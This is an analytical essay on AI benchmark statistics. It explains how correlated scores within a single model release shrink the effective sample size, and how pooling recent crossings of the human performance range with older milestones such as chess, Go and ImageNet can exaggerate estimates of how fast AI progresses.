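Kearns adjusted for model size instead of date. Scaling laws are empirical rules that relate a model's performance to the resources that went into it, such as its number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network). Kearns fitted a scaling curve to each of the 19 tasks and correlated the variation that the curves left unexplained. The mean correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.48, and the correlations for a few pairs of tasks became slightly negative. However, size explained only 12% to 52% of the variance on each task. Developers also improve their data and training methods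 over time, so part of the remaining 0.48 may be shared progress unrelated to size.

My best guess from these two figures is that the correlation between benchmark scores is around 0.5 to 0.6 after the general trend is removed, compared with 0.64 to 0.79 before. The scores are therefore far from independent, but their correlation is also well below the perfect correlation that would make a release count as a single observation.

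### Where benchmarks diverge

The same studies contain evidence that models differ in more than overall strength. In Epoch AI's analysis, the second component gives positive weights to benchmarks that require a model to act as an agent, for example by operating a computer or doing office tasks, and negative weights to video, visual physics and the hardest mathematics. The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI, which is why Epoch AI called it "Claudiness". The component is barely larger than one expected from random data. Ho and colleagues noticed a similar pattern, with Claude models doing better than their equation predicts on software engineering and worse on working out where a photograph was taken. But they used almost the same data, so their result adds little independent support.

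Zhu ran a more demanding test by hiding one benchmark at a time and predicting its scores from the other eleven. The results, averaged across the four work-like benchmarks, were as follows.

| Information used for the prediction | Variance explained in the hidden scores |
|---|---|
| Release timing and model size | 46% |
| Plain average of the other benchmarks | 77% |
| Three factors from the other benchmarks | 81% |

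The three factors correspond roughly to agentic work, academic knowledge and hard physics reasoning. Their advantage over the average is small, but its 95% interval excludes zero, and they also did better on seven of the eight other benchmarks. These results come from linear methods, which fitted the data best. With two methods based on decision trees, the plain average did clearly better, though Zhu points out that these methods fitted worse and handled extra inputs poorly with only 96 configurations. I read this as decent evidence both that there is more than one ability and that the additional ones matter much less than the first. About a fifth of the variance remains unexplained whether the factors or the average are used. Some of that must be noise, and some may be skill that only the hidden benchmark measures.

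Larger differences appear in how fast AI improves in different domains. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, measures progress with the *50% time horizon*. This is the length of task, in time taken by human professionals, that a model completes with 50% probability. Leaving aside a correction for lucky guesses, the calculation assumes that

P(success) = σ(β(log₂h − log₂t)),

where t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the model's horizon, and β determines how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. In METR's original set of tasks β was about 0.6. A model with a horizon of 100 minutes would then succeed on 77% of 25-minute tasks and 35% of 200-minute tasks. The equation has the same form as the ECI's, with human time standing in for difficulty. The two measures also agree well. Ho and colleagues could explain 85% of the variance in (log) time horizons from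 their capability scores.

The original time horizons covered only software and research tasks. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* applied the idea to nine existing benchmarks and to separate data on Tesla's self-driving software, using figures from the first half of 2025.

| Domain | 50% time horizon | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software, mathematics contests, science questions | 50 to over 200 minutes | 2 to 6 months | 4-fold to 64-fold |
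| Operating a computer visually | 40 to 100 times shorter | similar | similar |
| Tesla self-driving | measured by a different method | about 20 months (0.6 doublings a year) | 1.5-fold |
| Questions about videos | no clear relation between video length and difficulty | – | – |

A rank correlation captures almost none of the difference in how fast two abilities grow. If one ability grows 64-fold a year and another 1.5-fold, but both grow with every new system, the systems rank in the same order on both and the correlation is exactly 1. AI could still pass people at the first task a decade before the second. High correlations between benchmarks therefore don't imply that AI will cross the human baselines at the same time.

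The table's most striking figure, Tesla's, is the least relevant to crossings from a single release, because Tesla's software is a separate system that isn't tested on mathematics. Computer use is a better example, since general-purpose models are tested on both computer use and mathematics. METR estimated that computer use was about two years behind the intellectual domains. GPT-5.2's later results are consistent with that estimate, since it scored far above the human baseline on GPQA Diamond but well below it on OSWorld-Verified.

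The comparison is very uncertain. METR (2026) says its software horizons are commonly off by a factor of two in either direction, partly because it has only about 230 tasks. Growth rates seem more certain. The pseudonymous blogger ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human completion times and found that doubling times changed by less than 10%, though the horizons themselves could shift by a factor of 2.3.

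But equal growth rates may not mean equal progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 software tasks and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Raising a time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. In 2025 the horizons for computer use were on the order of minutes or less. If difficulty follows the same pattern for computer-use tasks, some of the rapid doubling in their horizons may have required little improvement in ability.

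The software time horizons have since grown too long for the existing tasks to measure well. By May 2026 METR was warning in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. On 20 November Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published an update for METR, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. It includes much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some capabilities are still improving exponentially, but models remain weaker at tasks that need judgment than at coding. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Even with this update, the cross-domain growth rates from 2025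 are still the most direct comparison.

### One deep ability or many separate efforts

Scores may rise together because of one general ability or because developers work on many skills separately. Epoch AI calls the first case a "deep" world and the second a "contingent" one, and sees precedents for both. AlphaGo, which played only Go, fits the contingent world. Early large language models fit the deep world, because they learned to predict ordinary web text and then beat specialised programs at many language tasks.

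Scores alone can hardly separate these explanations, because both imply covariances of the same form. In the deep world, let g be a model's general ability, and let its score on benchmark a be λₐg plus a term specific to that benchmark. The covariance between benchmarks a and b is then λₐλ_b × Var(g). In the contingent world there is no g, but suppose developers work more on every skill as their total effort m grows, so that the score on a is cₐm plus a term specific to that benchmark. The covariance is then cₐc_b × Var(m). Factor analysis would find one dominant factor in both worlds, and its output would not show whether that factor was general ability or total effort.

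Adjusting for release date doesn't solve the problem, because models from richer developers could still score higher on every benchmark than others released in the same month, whichever explanation is correct.

Evidence beyond the correlations themselves is more useful, but it is mixed. If the contingent view is right, benchmarks that developers ignore should lag behind. Ho and colleagues compared nine recent benchmarks that leading AI companies had publicly reported at least once with ten that they had not. Estimated capability was only two or three months' worth of progress higher on the reported ones, and random splits of the benchmarks often produced differences as large. I'd count this as modest support for the deep view, though the unreported benchmarks may test much the same skills as the reported ones.

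METR's November results somewhat favour the contingent view. Newsroom America explains that reinforcement learning, in which a model practises and is rewarded for success, has driven gains in coding and mathematics, where software can check the answers. It is harder to apply where success is vague or slow to confirm, and models are weaker there. We would expect this gap if each ability needed its own training. But tasks that require judgment might just be harder, in which case a single general ability would produce the same gap.

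Epoch AI gives more weight to developers' heavy investment in training data for particular industries, which would be strange if general ability were enough. Even this evidence isn't decisive, because training on one industry's tasks might also improve performance in others.

If benchmark scores rise together partly because of developers' business decisions, correlations measured on past models may not hold for future releases. For example, if a developer stopped paying for mathematics data, its new models' mathematics scores would no longer rise with the rest, and a correlation estimated from earlier models would be too high.

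Epoch AI suggests testing the explanations with a benchmark that measures something unusual and that no model has seen in training. If scores on it still followed general capability, that would favour the deep view. But outsiders don't know what the models saw in training, so they can't be sure which tasks are unusual. Benchmarks on which the best models do badly also tend to attract attention, so the ones people hear about may mislead them about how well abilities carry over.

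## How many independent observations a release supplies

Survey statisticians have a standard way to convert the correlation among observations into an equivalent number of independent observations. People who live together tend to resemble one another, so twenty people from four households give less information about a country than twenty people from twenty households. A *cluster* is a group of observations that share a cause and so resemble one another. A household is a cluster of people, and a release is a cluster of crossings.

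### The variance of a correlated average

Suppose someone estimates how long general-purpose models typically take to cross the human range by averaging the traversal times for m tasks from a single release. Each traversal time has variance σ² around the true average, and any two have correlation ρ. This ρ, the *intraclass correlation*, is also the share of the total variance that lies between clusters (here, releases).

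The variance of a sum is the sum of all the variances and covariances. Here there are m variances of σ² and m(m − 1) covariances of ρσ², because each crossing pairs with m − 1 others. Dividing the sum by m to get the mean divides its variance by m²:

Var(mean) = [mσ² + m(m − 1)ρσ²] / m² = (σ²/m) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

If the crossings were independent, the variance would be just σ²/m. The factor in brackets, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, is the *design effect*, and it measures how much the correlation inflates the variance. Dividing m by it gives the *effective sample size*, the number of independent observations that would be equally precise:

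effective sample size = m / [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

This variance also equals ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/m. The first term comes from factors that affect every crossing in the release, such as an unusually good training run, and adding benchmarks does not reduce it. The second term comes from factors specific to each task and shrinks as benchmarks are added.

Correlations differ between pairs of benchmarks, but the formula still holds if ρ is the mean of all the pairwise correlations. Bay and Yearick (2026) show this in *When More Sampling Hurts*, where they apply the formula to a model that answers the same question many times.

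### Why more benchmarks soon stop helping

The table gives the effective sample size for one release.

| ρ | 5 crossings | 20 crossings | 50 crossings | Limit, 1/ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 20 | 50 | none |
| 0.10 | 3.6 | 6.9 | 8.5 | 10 |
| 0.30 | 2.3 | 3.0 | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| 0.48 | 1.7 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.1 |
| 0.73 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The value 0.48 is Kearns's mean correlation between tasks after adjusting for model size, and 0.73 is the median Epoch AI found without any adjustment. Both are stand-ins for the correlation between traversal times, which nobody has measured.

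As m grows, the task-specific term approaches zero and the variance approaches ρσ², which is what 1/ρ independent observations would give. The effective sample size reaches half its limit of 1/ρ after only m = (1 − ρ)/ρ crossings, which is between two and three at ρ = 0.30 and barely more than one at ρ = 0.48.

*How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) inverts the formula to find how many correlated observations match n₀ independent ones: n₀(1 − ρ)/(1 − n₀ρ). At ρ = 0.30, matching three independent observations takes 21 crossings, matching 3.3 takes 231, and matching four is impossible.

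The same limit appears in practice when a language model rates one item repeatedly. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), ten ratings from the most self-consistent model were worth 1.116 independent ones, and twenty were worth 1.123.

In *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, Lizka (2026) guessed that 20 benchmarks showing the same trend might amount to something like 3 data points. Setting 20/(1 + 19ρ) equal to 3 gives ρ ≈ 0.30, which fits the third row of the table. Lizka disclaimed any real background in statistics, and "something like 3" could easily mean 2 or 4, which would put ρ at 0.47 or 0.21. The guess also concerned trends over time, which can agree across many releases, rather than the crossings in a single release. It is mainly useful for showing that a modest correlation is enough to remove most of the apparent evidence.

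The effective sample size describes the precision of an average, so it can mislead when used for other calculations. For example, suppose models pass half of all human baselines, and one release passes all twenty it attempts. If the passes were independent, the probability of this would be about one in a million. Treating them as 2.0 independent passes, the effective sample size when ρ = 0.48, would give 25%. A better method is to give each release its own pass rate, drawn from a distribution that produces the right correlation. With a beta distribution, the usual choice, the probability is about 11%. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives the same warning about tests for harmful outputs and recommends the same kind of model.

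### Nine judges and 5,180 questions

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how much correlation shrinks a sample of AI judges. Nine models from seven model families judged how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one contradicts the other. The majority answer of 100 people counted as correct. The errors of any two models had an average correlation of 0.391, so the nine votes were equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent ones. Five votes were equivalent to 1.96. When all nine models agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never be unanimously wrong.

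The figure of 0.391 describes errors on single questions, so it doesn't carry over to crossings. But the models came from competing companies and still made many of the same mistakes, so even separate releases may not be fully independent, and counting releases may overstate the number of independent observations.

The reduction is much larger in the second case. In *DiagnosticIQ*, De Silva, Patel and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark on maintaining equipment such as chillers and boilers, and generated 5,180 of its questions from only 118 expert-written rules, or about 44 per rule. They report an intraclass correlation of 0.896 between questions from the same rule. The design effect is therefore 1 + 43 × 0.896, or about 40, so the 5,180 questions are worth only about 130 independent ones.

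The fortyfold reduction is probably too large, judging by other results in the same paper. If two questions from the same rule correlated at 0.9, a model would get nearly all or nearly none of each rule's questions right. For a model with 75% accuracy overall, the standard deviation of accuracy across rules would be about 0.41, but De Silva and colleagues observed an average of 0.222. Their confidence intervals were 3.2 times as wide when they used the rule, rather than the question, as the unit. That corresponds to a design effect of about 10 (3.2²), a correlation of about 0.2 and an effective sample of roughly 500 questions. The published 0.896 is about the value expected for a different quantity, the reliability of a rule's average over all 44 questions.

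A tenfold loss of independent observations still changes the conclusions. If every question counts as independent, the difference between the top two models has a p-value of 0.15. Counting each rule as one observation instead raises the p-value to 0.51, so the benchmark gives almost no reason to prefer either model. The example also shows that the formula is most likely to go wrong when ρ describes the wrong thing, which can put the answer off by a factor of four.

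### Scores that rise together and times that don't

For evidence about speed, ρ must be the correlation between traversal times within a release. For a study of crossing dates, it would be the correlation between how early or late each crossing came relative to the trend. The published figures are correlations between scores across models, which can be very different from either of these.

Suppose that a single underlying capability determines all scores and rises at v points a year. If the human range on a task covers W points of that capability, AI crosses it in T = W/v years. Taking logarithms separates the two causes: log T = log W − log v. Tasks that AI crosses in the same period share the speed v, but each has its own width W. If widths and speeds are unrelated, the correlation between the (log) traversal times in one period is

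ρ = Var(log v) / [Var(log v) + Var(log W)].

The correlation between scores doesn't appear in this equation. If v were the same in every period, ρ would be zero, even though one capability determined every score.

Epoch AI's capability index gives WeirdML and ARC-AGI the same difficulty but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21, respectively. An invented human range of 30% to 70% on each test would cover 21.2 points of capability on WeirdML and 8.1 on ARC-AGI. If capability rises 10 points a year, AI takes 2.1 years to cross that range on WeirdML and 0.8 years on ARC-AGI. The rank correlation between the tests is 1, because every model that does better on one also does better on the other, yet the crossing takes 2.6 times as long on WeirdML.

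Real scores show a similar mismatch. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) collected benchmark results for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, rose by 9 percentage points a year, and scores on MATH, a set of competition problems, rose by 34. Even after Krakauer removed the time trend from the scores, MMLU's correlation with each of the other four main benchmarks, including MATH, was between 0.76 and 0.79.

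Score correlations also depend heavily on which models are in the sample:

- Krakauer reports that removing the time trend lowered the mean correlation from 0.82 to 0.71. The 0.82 appears to come from a different set of benchmarks, however. For the five behind the 0.71, the share of variance in the first principal component implies a starting value of about 0.87, so the trend accounted for more of the correlation than the reported drop suggests.
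- On four benchmarks, the mean correlation was 0.90 among models from early 2023 to March 2024, 0.73 among those from the following months, and 0.43 among those released from September 2024 onwards. The last group contains only four models, so the decline could easily be due to chance.
- Sha and Zhao (2026), in *BenchScope*, found a correlation of 0.50 between MATH and MuSR, a reasoning test, across 4,576 models. In a selected group of 188 models, it was −0.64. They attribute the reversal to differences in model size.

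A dataset of traversal times would not necessarily solve the problem, because release dates can also make the recorded times correlated. GPT-4's six clear crossings all have the same recorded interval because they fall between the same two releases. An estimate of ρ from many such releases would be close to 1 whether or not the true times were similar, so it would be weak evidence that each release is a single observation.

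### The data that would settle it

Estimating the right ρ would take several releases that each completed the crossing of the human range on several tasks. Every task would need a beginner baseline and an expert baseline, and enough dated scores in between to show when AI passed each one. The calculation itself is then short. Take three releases with three crossings each, and invented traversal times of 2, 3 and 4 years for the first, 4, 5 and 6 for the second, and 6, 7 and 8 for the third. The variance within each release is 1. The release averages are 3, 5 and 7, and their variance, multiplied by the three crossings per release, is 12. The standard estimate is

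ρ = (12 − 1) / (12 + 2 × 1) = 0.79.

The nine crossings would provide about as much information as 3.5 independent ones. This estimate would be very imprecise because it depends on the spread of only three averages, one per release.

A table of benchmark scores doesn't contain enough information for this calculation, because it usually doesn't show where the human range begins and ends or when AI entered it. Measuring even one traversal time can take a lot of work. For ImageNet, AI Impacts had to recruit people to establish the beginner level, which AI took more than 14 years to reach before crossing the human range in three. Most benchmarks for general-purpose models are too new to have such a record.

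Many benchmarks also lack usable human scores. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) examines 60 language model benchmarks and defines when a benchmark stops distinguishing the best models. The definition leaves out human performance because baselines are often unavailable or inconsistently measured. AI crosses the human range on each task only once, so if nobody measured the crossing at the time, researchers can't measure it later.

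### When a release is exactly one observation

The effective sample size equals 1 only if there is a single crossing or if ρ = 1, and the scores suggest that ρ = 1 is unlikely. GPT-4 passed the median test-taker on some exams but not others. De Silva and colleagues found that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 5.8 points lower on their maintenance questions than an earlier Sonnet model, even though general science scores had improved.

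If traversal times were as strongly correlated as scores are after removing the general trend (ρ of about 0.5 to 0.7), twenty crossings would be worth 1.4 to 1.9 independent ones. Counting the release as one observation would then understate the evidence by less than half, while counting twenty would overstate it more than tenfold. Counting one is the better rule, although the true ρ could be low enough to make it a poor one: at ρ = 0.10, twenty crossings are worth about seven independent ones.

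There is another sense in which a release can't supply more than one observation, whatever the value of ρ. The effective sample size compares a release with independent single crossings, each of which is a noisy measure of how fast its release was. Someone who wants to know about general-purpose models as a class might instead ask how close the crossings come to measuring one release perfectly. The answer is

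mρ / [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

At ρ = 0.48, one crossing gives 48% of the information in a perfectly measured release, and twenty give 95%. The figure approaches 100% but never exceeds it. More benchmarks measure one release's speed more precisely, but they don't show how much speed varies between releases.

*Model validation in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026) gives a medical example of the same issue, using 600 short segments of brain recordings taken from 30 people. The sample size is 30 for a claim about how well a system will work on new people, but the 600 segments can all be informative for a claim about those same 30 people.

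Kaur makes a similar point about experts who try to provoke harmful behaviour from a model. An expert who sends a hundred prompts, choosing each in response to the last answer, has run one trial. A second trial requires somebody to start again without using what the first attempt revealed.

### Breadth as evidence

The release is the natural unit for measuring how fast general-purpose models cross the human range. Crossings from the same release are redundant as evidence about speed because they share a cause, the model itself. But when the question is how broad that model is, the model is what we are studying, so each distinct domain adds information.

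Suppose a model passes the human baseline in some unknown share of all domains, and someone tests it in randomly chosen domains. Given that share, the results are independent, so twenty tests are twenty observations about this model. If every share was equally likely before testing, one pass in one test gives the model a 2/3 probability of passing in the next domain. Twenty passes in twenty tests raise it to 21/22, or about 95%.

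The best case for treating breadth as evidence in its own right is that a model that beats people at law exams, biology and desktop software can't owe all of that to one narrow trick. A single crossing might come from a technique that works on only one problem, as with the chess programs. The model's broad success also makes success in untested domains more likely. Someone who throws away nineteen of the twenty crossings because they came from one release loses this information.

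The calculation does assume that the domains are distinct and representative, and benchmark names are a poor guide to either. Sha and Zhao measured *effective dimensionality*, which estimates how many separate directions of variation a set of scores contains. MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, covers 14 subjects from biology to economics, but scores by subject have an effective dimensionality of only 1.1. Six benchmarks on a public leaderboard had one of 1.7. When m benchmarks have equal variances and a common correlation r, the formula becomes

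m / [1 + (m − 1)r²].

Sha and Zhao's measure resembles the effective sample size, but uses r squared in place of r. For twenty benchmarks with r = 0.48, it gives 3.7. If the traversal times had the same correlation, their effective sample size would be 2.0, so closely related formulas can give different counts for different questions. Sha and Zhao stress that their measure is a screening tool and should not be read literally as a number of abilities.

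A domain far from the usual tests therefore adds more information about breadth than another mathematics contest does. In industrial maintenance, for example, nine engineering practitioners averaged 45% on a sample of 40 questions, and 21 of 29 models scored higher. The baseline is fairly low because the practitioners were not certified specialists, but developers have had less reason to concentrate their training on this area.

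The reply to the argument from breadth is that breadth across any number of domains is still one fact about one model. It could result from an unusually good training run or an unusually large budget. Finding out whether broad models are typical, or whether they are arriving faster, requires more models. Krakauer points out that psychologists use "general intelligence" to describe correlations between abilities across many people, not the number of things one person can do. By that definition, a list of the baselines a single model has passed can't establish a general factor, however long it is.

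One fact can still be strong evidence. Kaur calculates how much a test should change the odds between two hypotheses. If a procedure provokes harmful behaviour from 90% of dangerous models and only 10% of safe ones, a single failure to provoke any shifts the odds ninefold towards safety. If a dangerous model produces harmful outputs on 1 in 1,000 prompts and a safe one on 1 in 2,000, an ordinary benchmark would need about 4,400 prompts to shift the odds as far. Similarly, one release that surpasses people in twenty unrelated domains could be decisive evidence against the view that every skill needs its own system. It would be much weaker evidence about speed. If ρ is 0.48, twenty crossings from one release give no more precise an estimate of the average traversal time than one crossing from each of two independent releases.

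## What pooling with older milestones does to estimated speed

Researchers often present crossings from recent models alongside older milestones such as ImageNet. Sometimes they also *pool* them, which means putting crossings from different systems and periods into one dataset and weighting each equally. Pooling can make AI seem to cross the human range far faster than the evidence supports, mainly because recent models supply so many of the entries.

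### Charts that combine old and new benchmarks

*Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) includes an influential chart of this kind. It has one line for each benchmark, including MNIST (reading handwritten digits), Switchboard (transcribing phone calls), ImageNet and GLUE (a set of language tasks). Every line starts at −1, the first AI result, and reaches 0 at human performance. Kiela and colleagues concluded that reaching human performance used to take decades and now routinely takes a few years. They were arguing that benchmarks become obsolete too quickly (GLUE lasted less than a year), not trying to estimate traversal times. They had built a platform on which people write new questions that current models get wrong.

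In 2023 Kiela and three co-authors extended the chart in *Plotting Progress in AI*, a blog post for the company Contextual AI. The post gives the formula behind the lines:

scaled score = (X − H) / |S − H|,

where X is an AI system's score, H is the human score, and S is the best AI score in the paper that introduced the benchmark. On GPQA, where experts scored 65%, Margondai and colleagues give 39% for the best model when researchers built the test. A later model with 52% would be at (52 − 65)/26 = −0.5, halfway up. If the first model had scored 60%, its line would still have climbed from −1 to 0, so the height of a line gives no information about how much of the human range it covers.

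The test conditions also differ between the curves. Researchers used to train a model on a benchmark's own examples before testing it. After GPT-3, they increasingly gave models only a few examples in the prompt, or none, which Contextual AI notes made the newer curves slightly less steep.

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), written by 96 experts led by Yoshua Bengio, reused six of the 2021 series in a chart running from 1998 to 2024 and added recent tests such as GPQA and MMLU. The caption mentions twice that early results came from models that were not general-purpose. This matters because the systems behind the MNIST line could read digits and little else, while a single recent model could appear on all of the newer lines.

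The next edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (February 2026), charts only general-purpose systems, from April 2023 to November 2025, on four benchmarks in programming, mathematics and science. Stanford HAI's 2026 AI Index still combines old and new results, with 11 series from 2012 to 2025. It plots each year's best score as a percentage of the human baseline, so a score of 66.3% on OSWorld, where the baseline is about 72.4%, becomes 92%. This scale doesn't depend on the first model's score, but the chart includes both networks that only classify photographs and agents that repair software.

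None of these charts includes an average traversal time. But a reader who concludes from the steep lines clustered on the right that AI now crosses the human range in about a year has, in effect, given every line equal weight.

### Four older milestones and one invented release

A small example shows how much those votes matter. AI Impacts' traversal times for chess, Go, StarCraft and ImageNet are roughly 49, 30, 20 and 3 years. A geometric mean, which multiplies n values and takes the nth root, suits times that differ this much, and its inverse is the geometric mean of the speeds:

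(49 × 30 × 20 × 3)^(1/4) = 88,200^(1/4) = 17.2 years.

Now suppose that one general-purpose release finishes crossing the human range on 20 tasks, and that each crossing took exactly one year. The crossings are invented, but one year is plausible, since Margondai and colleagues find that AI has repeatedly gone from well below expert level to expert level in one to two years.

| Dataset | Entries | Geometric mean | Ordinary mean | Median |
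|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four older milestones | 4 | 17.2 years | 25.5 years | 25 years |
| Older milestones plus 20 invented crossings | 24 | 1.6 years | 5.1 years | 1 year |
| Older milestones plus the release, counted once | 5 | 9.8 years | 20.6 years | 20 years |

Pooling raises the estimated speed from about 6% of the human range per year to 62%, nearly elevenfold, because of one new model. The release's 20 crossings each multiply 88,200 by 1, which leaves it unchanged, so the average falls only because we take the 24th root instead of the fourth. With five crossings from the release, the average would be 3.5 years, and with fifty it would be 1.2. If the release had instead crossed the range on one exam with 14 subjects, scoring the subjects separately would lower the average from 9.8 years to 1.9, although the model and the questions would be the same.

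Among the older milestones, the 30 years that Grace gives for Go and the 20 years for StarCraft are minimums. The chess figure is also a minimum if, as AI Impacts puts it, machines entered the human range in 1957 "at the latest". The true average for the four is therefore probably above 17.2 years. If Go took 40 years, the average would be 18.5 years, but the same change would raise the pooled average only from 1.61 to 1.63 years.

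Counting the release once is better, but the resulting figure of 9.8 years still depends on which milestones are included. Adding AI Impacts' figure of about 38 years for English draughts would raise it to 12.2 years.

### False precision and a shifted average

Pooling shifts the average here and also overstates its certainty, but only the second problem comes from correlation. If the 20 invented crossings had taken 17.2 years each, adding them would leave the average at 17.2 years. A standard calculation would still treat all 24 observations as independent, which would make that average look much more certain than it is.

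We can work out the size of this error under simple assumptions. Let all 24 logarithms of traversal times have the same expected value and the same variance σ². The four older times are independent, and the 20 new ones have a correlation of 0.48 with each other, one of the stand-in values used for benchmark scores earlier. The variance of the pooled average is then

[4 + 20 × (1 + 19 × 0.48)]σ² / 24² = 0.36σ².

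Assuming independence gives a variance of σ²/24, or 0.04σ², and a standard error about a third of its true size, though the estimate is still right on average. The four older milestones alone would give a variance of σ²/4, or 0.25σ². Adding the 20 crossings with equal weights raises it to 0.36σ², because most of the weight then goes to one release. Averaging the release's crossings first and counting that average as one observation gives 0.18σ².

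The average itself shifts only if the number of crossings in a cluster is related to how fast they are. Medical statisticians call this *informative cluster size*, which *Estimands in cluster-randomized trials* defines as an association between the number of participants in a cluster and their outcomes. It arises in dental research, one of the applications in *Methods for Observed-Cluster Inference When Cluster Size Is Informative*, because people who have lost teeth to disease contribute fewer teeth to a study. An average over all teeth therefore makes the typical mouth look healthier than it is.

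Pooling AI milestones can give too much weight to fast crossings, because a chess program supplies one slow crossing while a general-purpose model may supply dozens of fast ones. The way people record dates probably strengthens this link between the number of crossings and their speed. When a new model is far ahead of its predecessor, it goes from below the human range to above it on more tasks at once, and the recorded crossing time for each of those tasks is at most the gap between the two releases.

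The size of the shift follows from a short formula. Let N be the number of crossings in a cluster and L the cluster's average log traversal time. Then

average over crossings − average over clusters = Cov(N, L) / mean(N).

The example has five clusters, with 1, 1, 1, 1 and 20 crossings. Their mean size is 4.8 and the covariance is −8.65. Dividing the covariance by the mean size gives a difference of −1.80 on the log scale, which multiplies the average by e^(−1.80), or 0.165, and reduces it from 9.8 years to 1.6. If cluster size were unrelated to speed, the covariance would be zero and the two averages would be equal, however strongly the crossings were correlated.

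The two averages differ by a factor of six in the invented example, but usually by much less in real trials. *Informative cluster size in cluster-randomised trials* compares them in TRIGGER, a trial that assigned whole hospitals to different blood transfusion policies. Some results differed by more than 10%, always in the same direction, and a simulation suggested that chance was an unlikely explanation. There is no formal test for informative cluster size, so the paper recommends calculating both averages and comparing them.

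Either average can be valid. The *CRT-Estimands Framework*, a set of guidelines for trials that randomise groups, treats them as answers to different questions, one about the typical individual and the other about the typical cluster. Both questions make sense for hospitals, because patients exist whether or not anyone runs a trial. The case for averaging over crossings is weaker, because the number of crossings depends on how many benchmarks people have written and how finely they have divided them. Averaging over releases avoids this problem. *Review of methods for handling confounding by cluster and informative cluster size* explains that dividing each crossing's weight by the number of crossings in its release is enough to produce this average.

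Giving a release extra weight for its extra information would produce an average that describes neither the typical crossing nor the typical release. At a correlation of 0.48, 20 crossings are worth about 2.0 independent ones, so the release would count twice and the average would be 6.7 years. The commentary *Estimands in cluster trials* warns that weights chosen for precision, as these would be, can reintroduce the bias when cluster size is informative.

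### Where the clock starts

Even if each release is counted only once, its traversal times may not measure the same thing as the older ones. AI Impacts tried to measure from when AI reached the level of a human beginner. Charts that follow Kiela's formula measure from the first model's score, which may be well above or below a beginner's.

If the first model is below beginner level, the recorded time to cross the human range is too long and AI progress looks too slow. On the MATH competition problems, general-purpose systems scored about 5% in 2021. Three years later OpenAI's o1 scored 94.8%, level with a gold medallist from the International Mathematical Olympiad, according to the *International AI Safety Report*. The easiest of these problems are at primary-school level, so an adult beginner would probably get more than 5% of them right. Some of those three years therefore passed before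 AI entered the human range. ImageNet's yearly contest began in 2010 with systems that were also below beginner level. Counting from that year would give a traversal time of five years, compared with AI Impacts' figure of three.

If the first model is already inside the human range, the bias is in the opposite direction, and the recorded time is too short. GPQA's line begins at 39%, so any part of the human range below that is missing. New benchmarks also tend to make the recorded start too late, because an earlier model that could have scored 39% had no test to take. For chess and Go, AI Impacts could at least look for the first programs that played as well as a beginner, however poor the records were.

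Whether the estimated speed is too high or too low overall depends on the mix of benchmarks. Tests on which the first models scored close to zero tend to understate speed, while expert-level tests on which the first models did moderately well tend to overstate it. Readers can't tell these two kinds of test apart on a chart that sets every starting score to −1.

### Which tasks get a benchmark

AI can cross a human baseline only on a task that has a benchmark, and people tend to build benchmarks where they expect progress and can score the results. Stanford HAI notes that physical tasks are especially hard to standardise, because surroundings are unpredictable, hardware varies, and there are many acceptable ways to do the job. Robots succeed on 89.4% of tasks in RLBench, which is run in simulation, but on only 12% of real household tasks. A plot that included only the RLBench result would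 make robots look much more capable than one that included only the household result.

Studies of benchmarks have to make the same kind of choice. Akhtar and colleagues reviewed 61 reports from AI developers, which used 190 benchmarks. Benchmarks drawn from these reports had to appear in at least five of them, and every benchmark in the study had to be text-only and have good leaderboard data. *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (2022) concentrated on computer vision and language, which it calls highly productive areas. It also cites earlier work showing that a few prominent organisations introduced many of the most widely used datasets. These choices are sensible for studying how benchmarks become saturated, but if the resulting tasks are treated as a sample of everything people can do, they probably make AI progress look faster than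 it is.

The evidence for this bias is weaker than it first appears. Akhtar and colleagues studied 60 benchmarks and found almost no correlation (0.05) between how often developers reported a benchmark and how *saturated* it was, meaning how far it had lost the ability to separate the best models. But they selected benchmarks that were frequently used, so their result can't show much about the ones developers ignore, and saturation isn't the same as passing a human baseline.

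Benchmark designers also create the opposite bias when they look for tasks that current models fail. This leaves out tasks that AI has already mastered, which makes AI look slower. For example, people wrote the questions in ANLI, a test of whether one statement follows from another, to fool particular models. According to Kiela and colleagues, models that scored over 90% on older tests of the same skill couldn't exceed 50% on ANLI's second and third rounds.

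However, the same method can later create the appearance of progress where there is none. If designers keep only the questions one model gets wrong, that model scores zero by construction, while an equally able model with different weaknesses will get some of them right. On a chart, this looks like rapid improvement. Kiela and colleagues knew this and planned to use two different kinds of model for the next round, so that the questions would depend less on one model's weaknesses. On balance, benchmark selection probably still exaggerates speed, but the size of the effect is hard to estimate and could differ a lot between fields.

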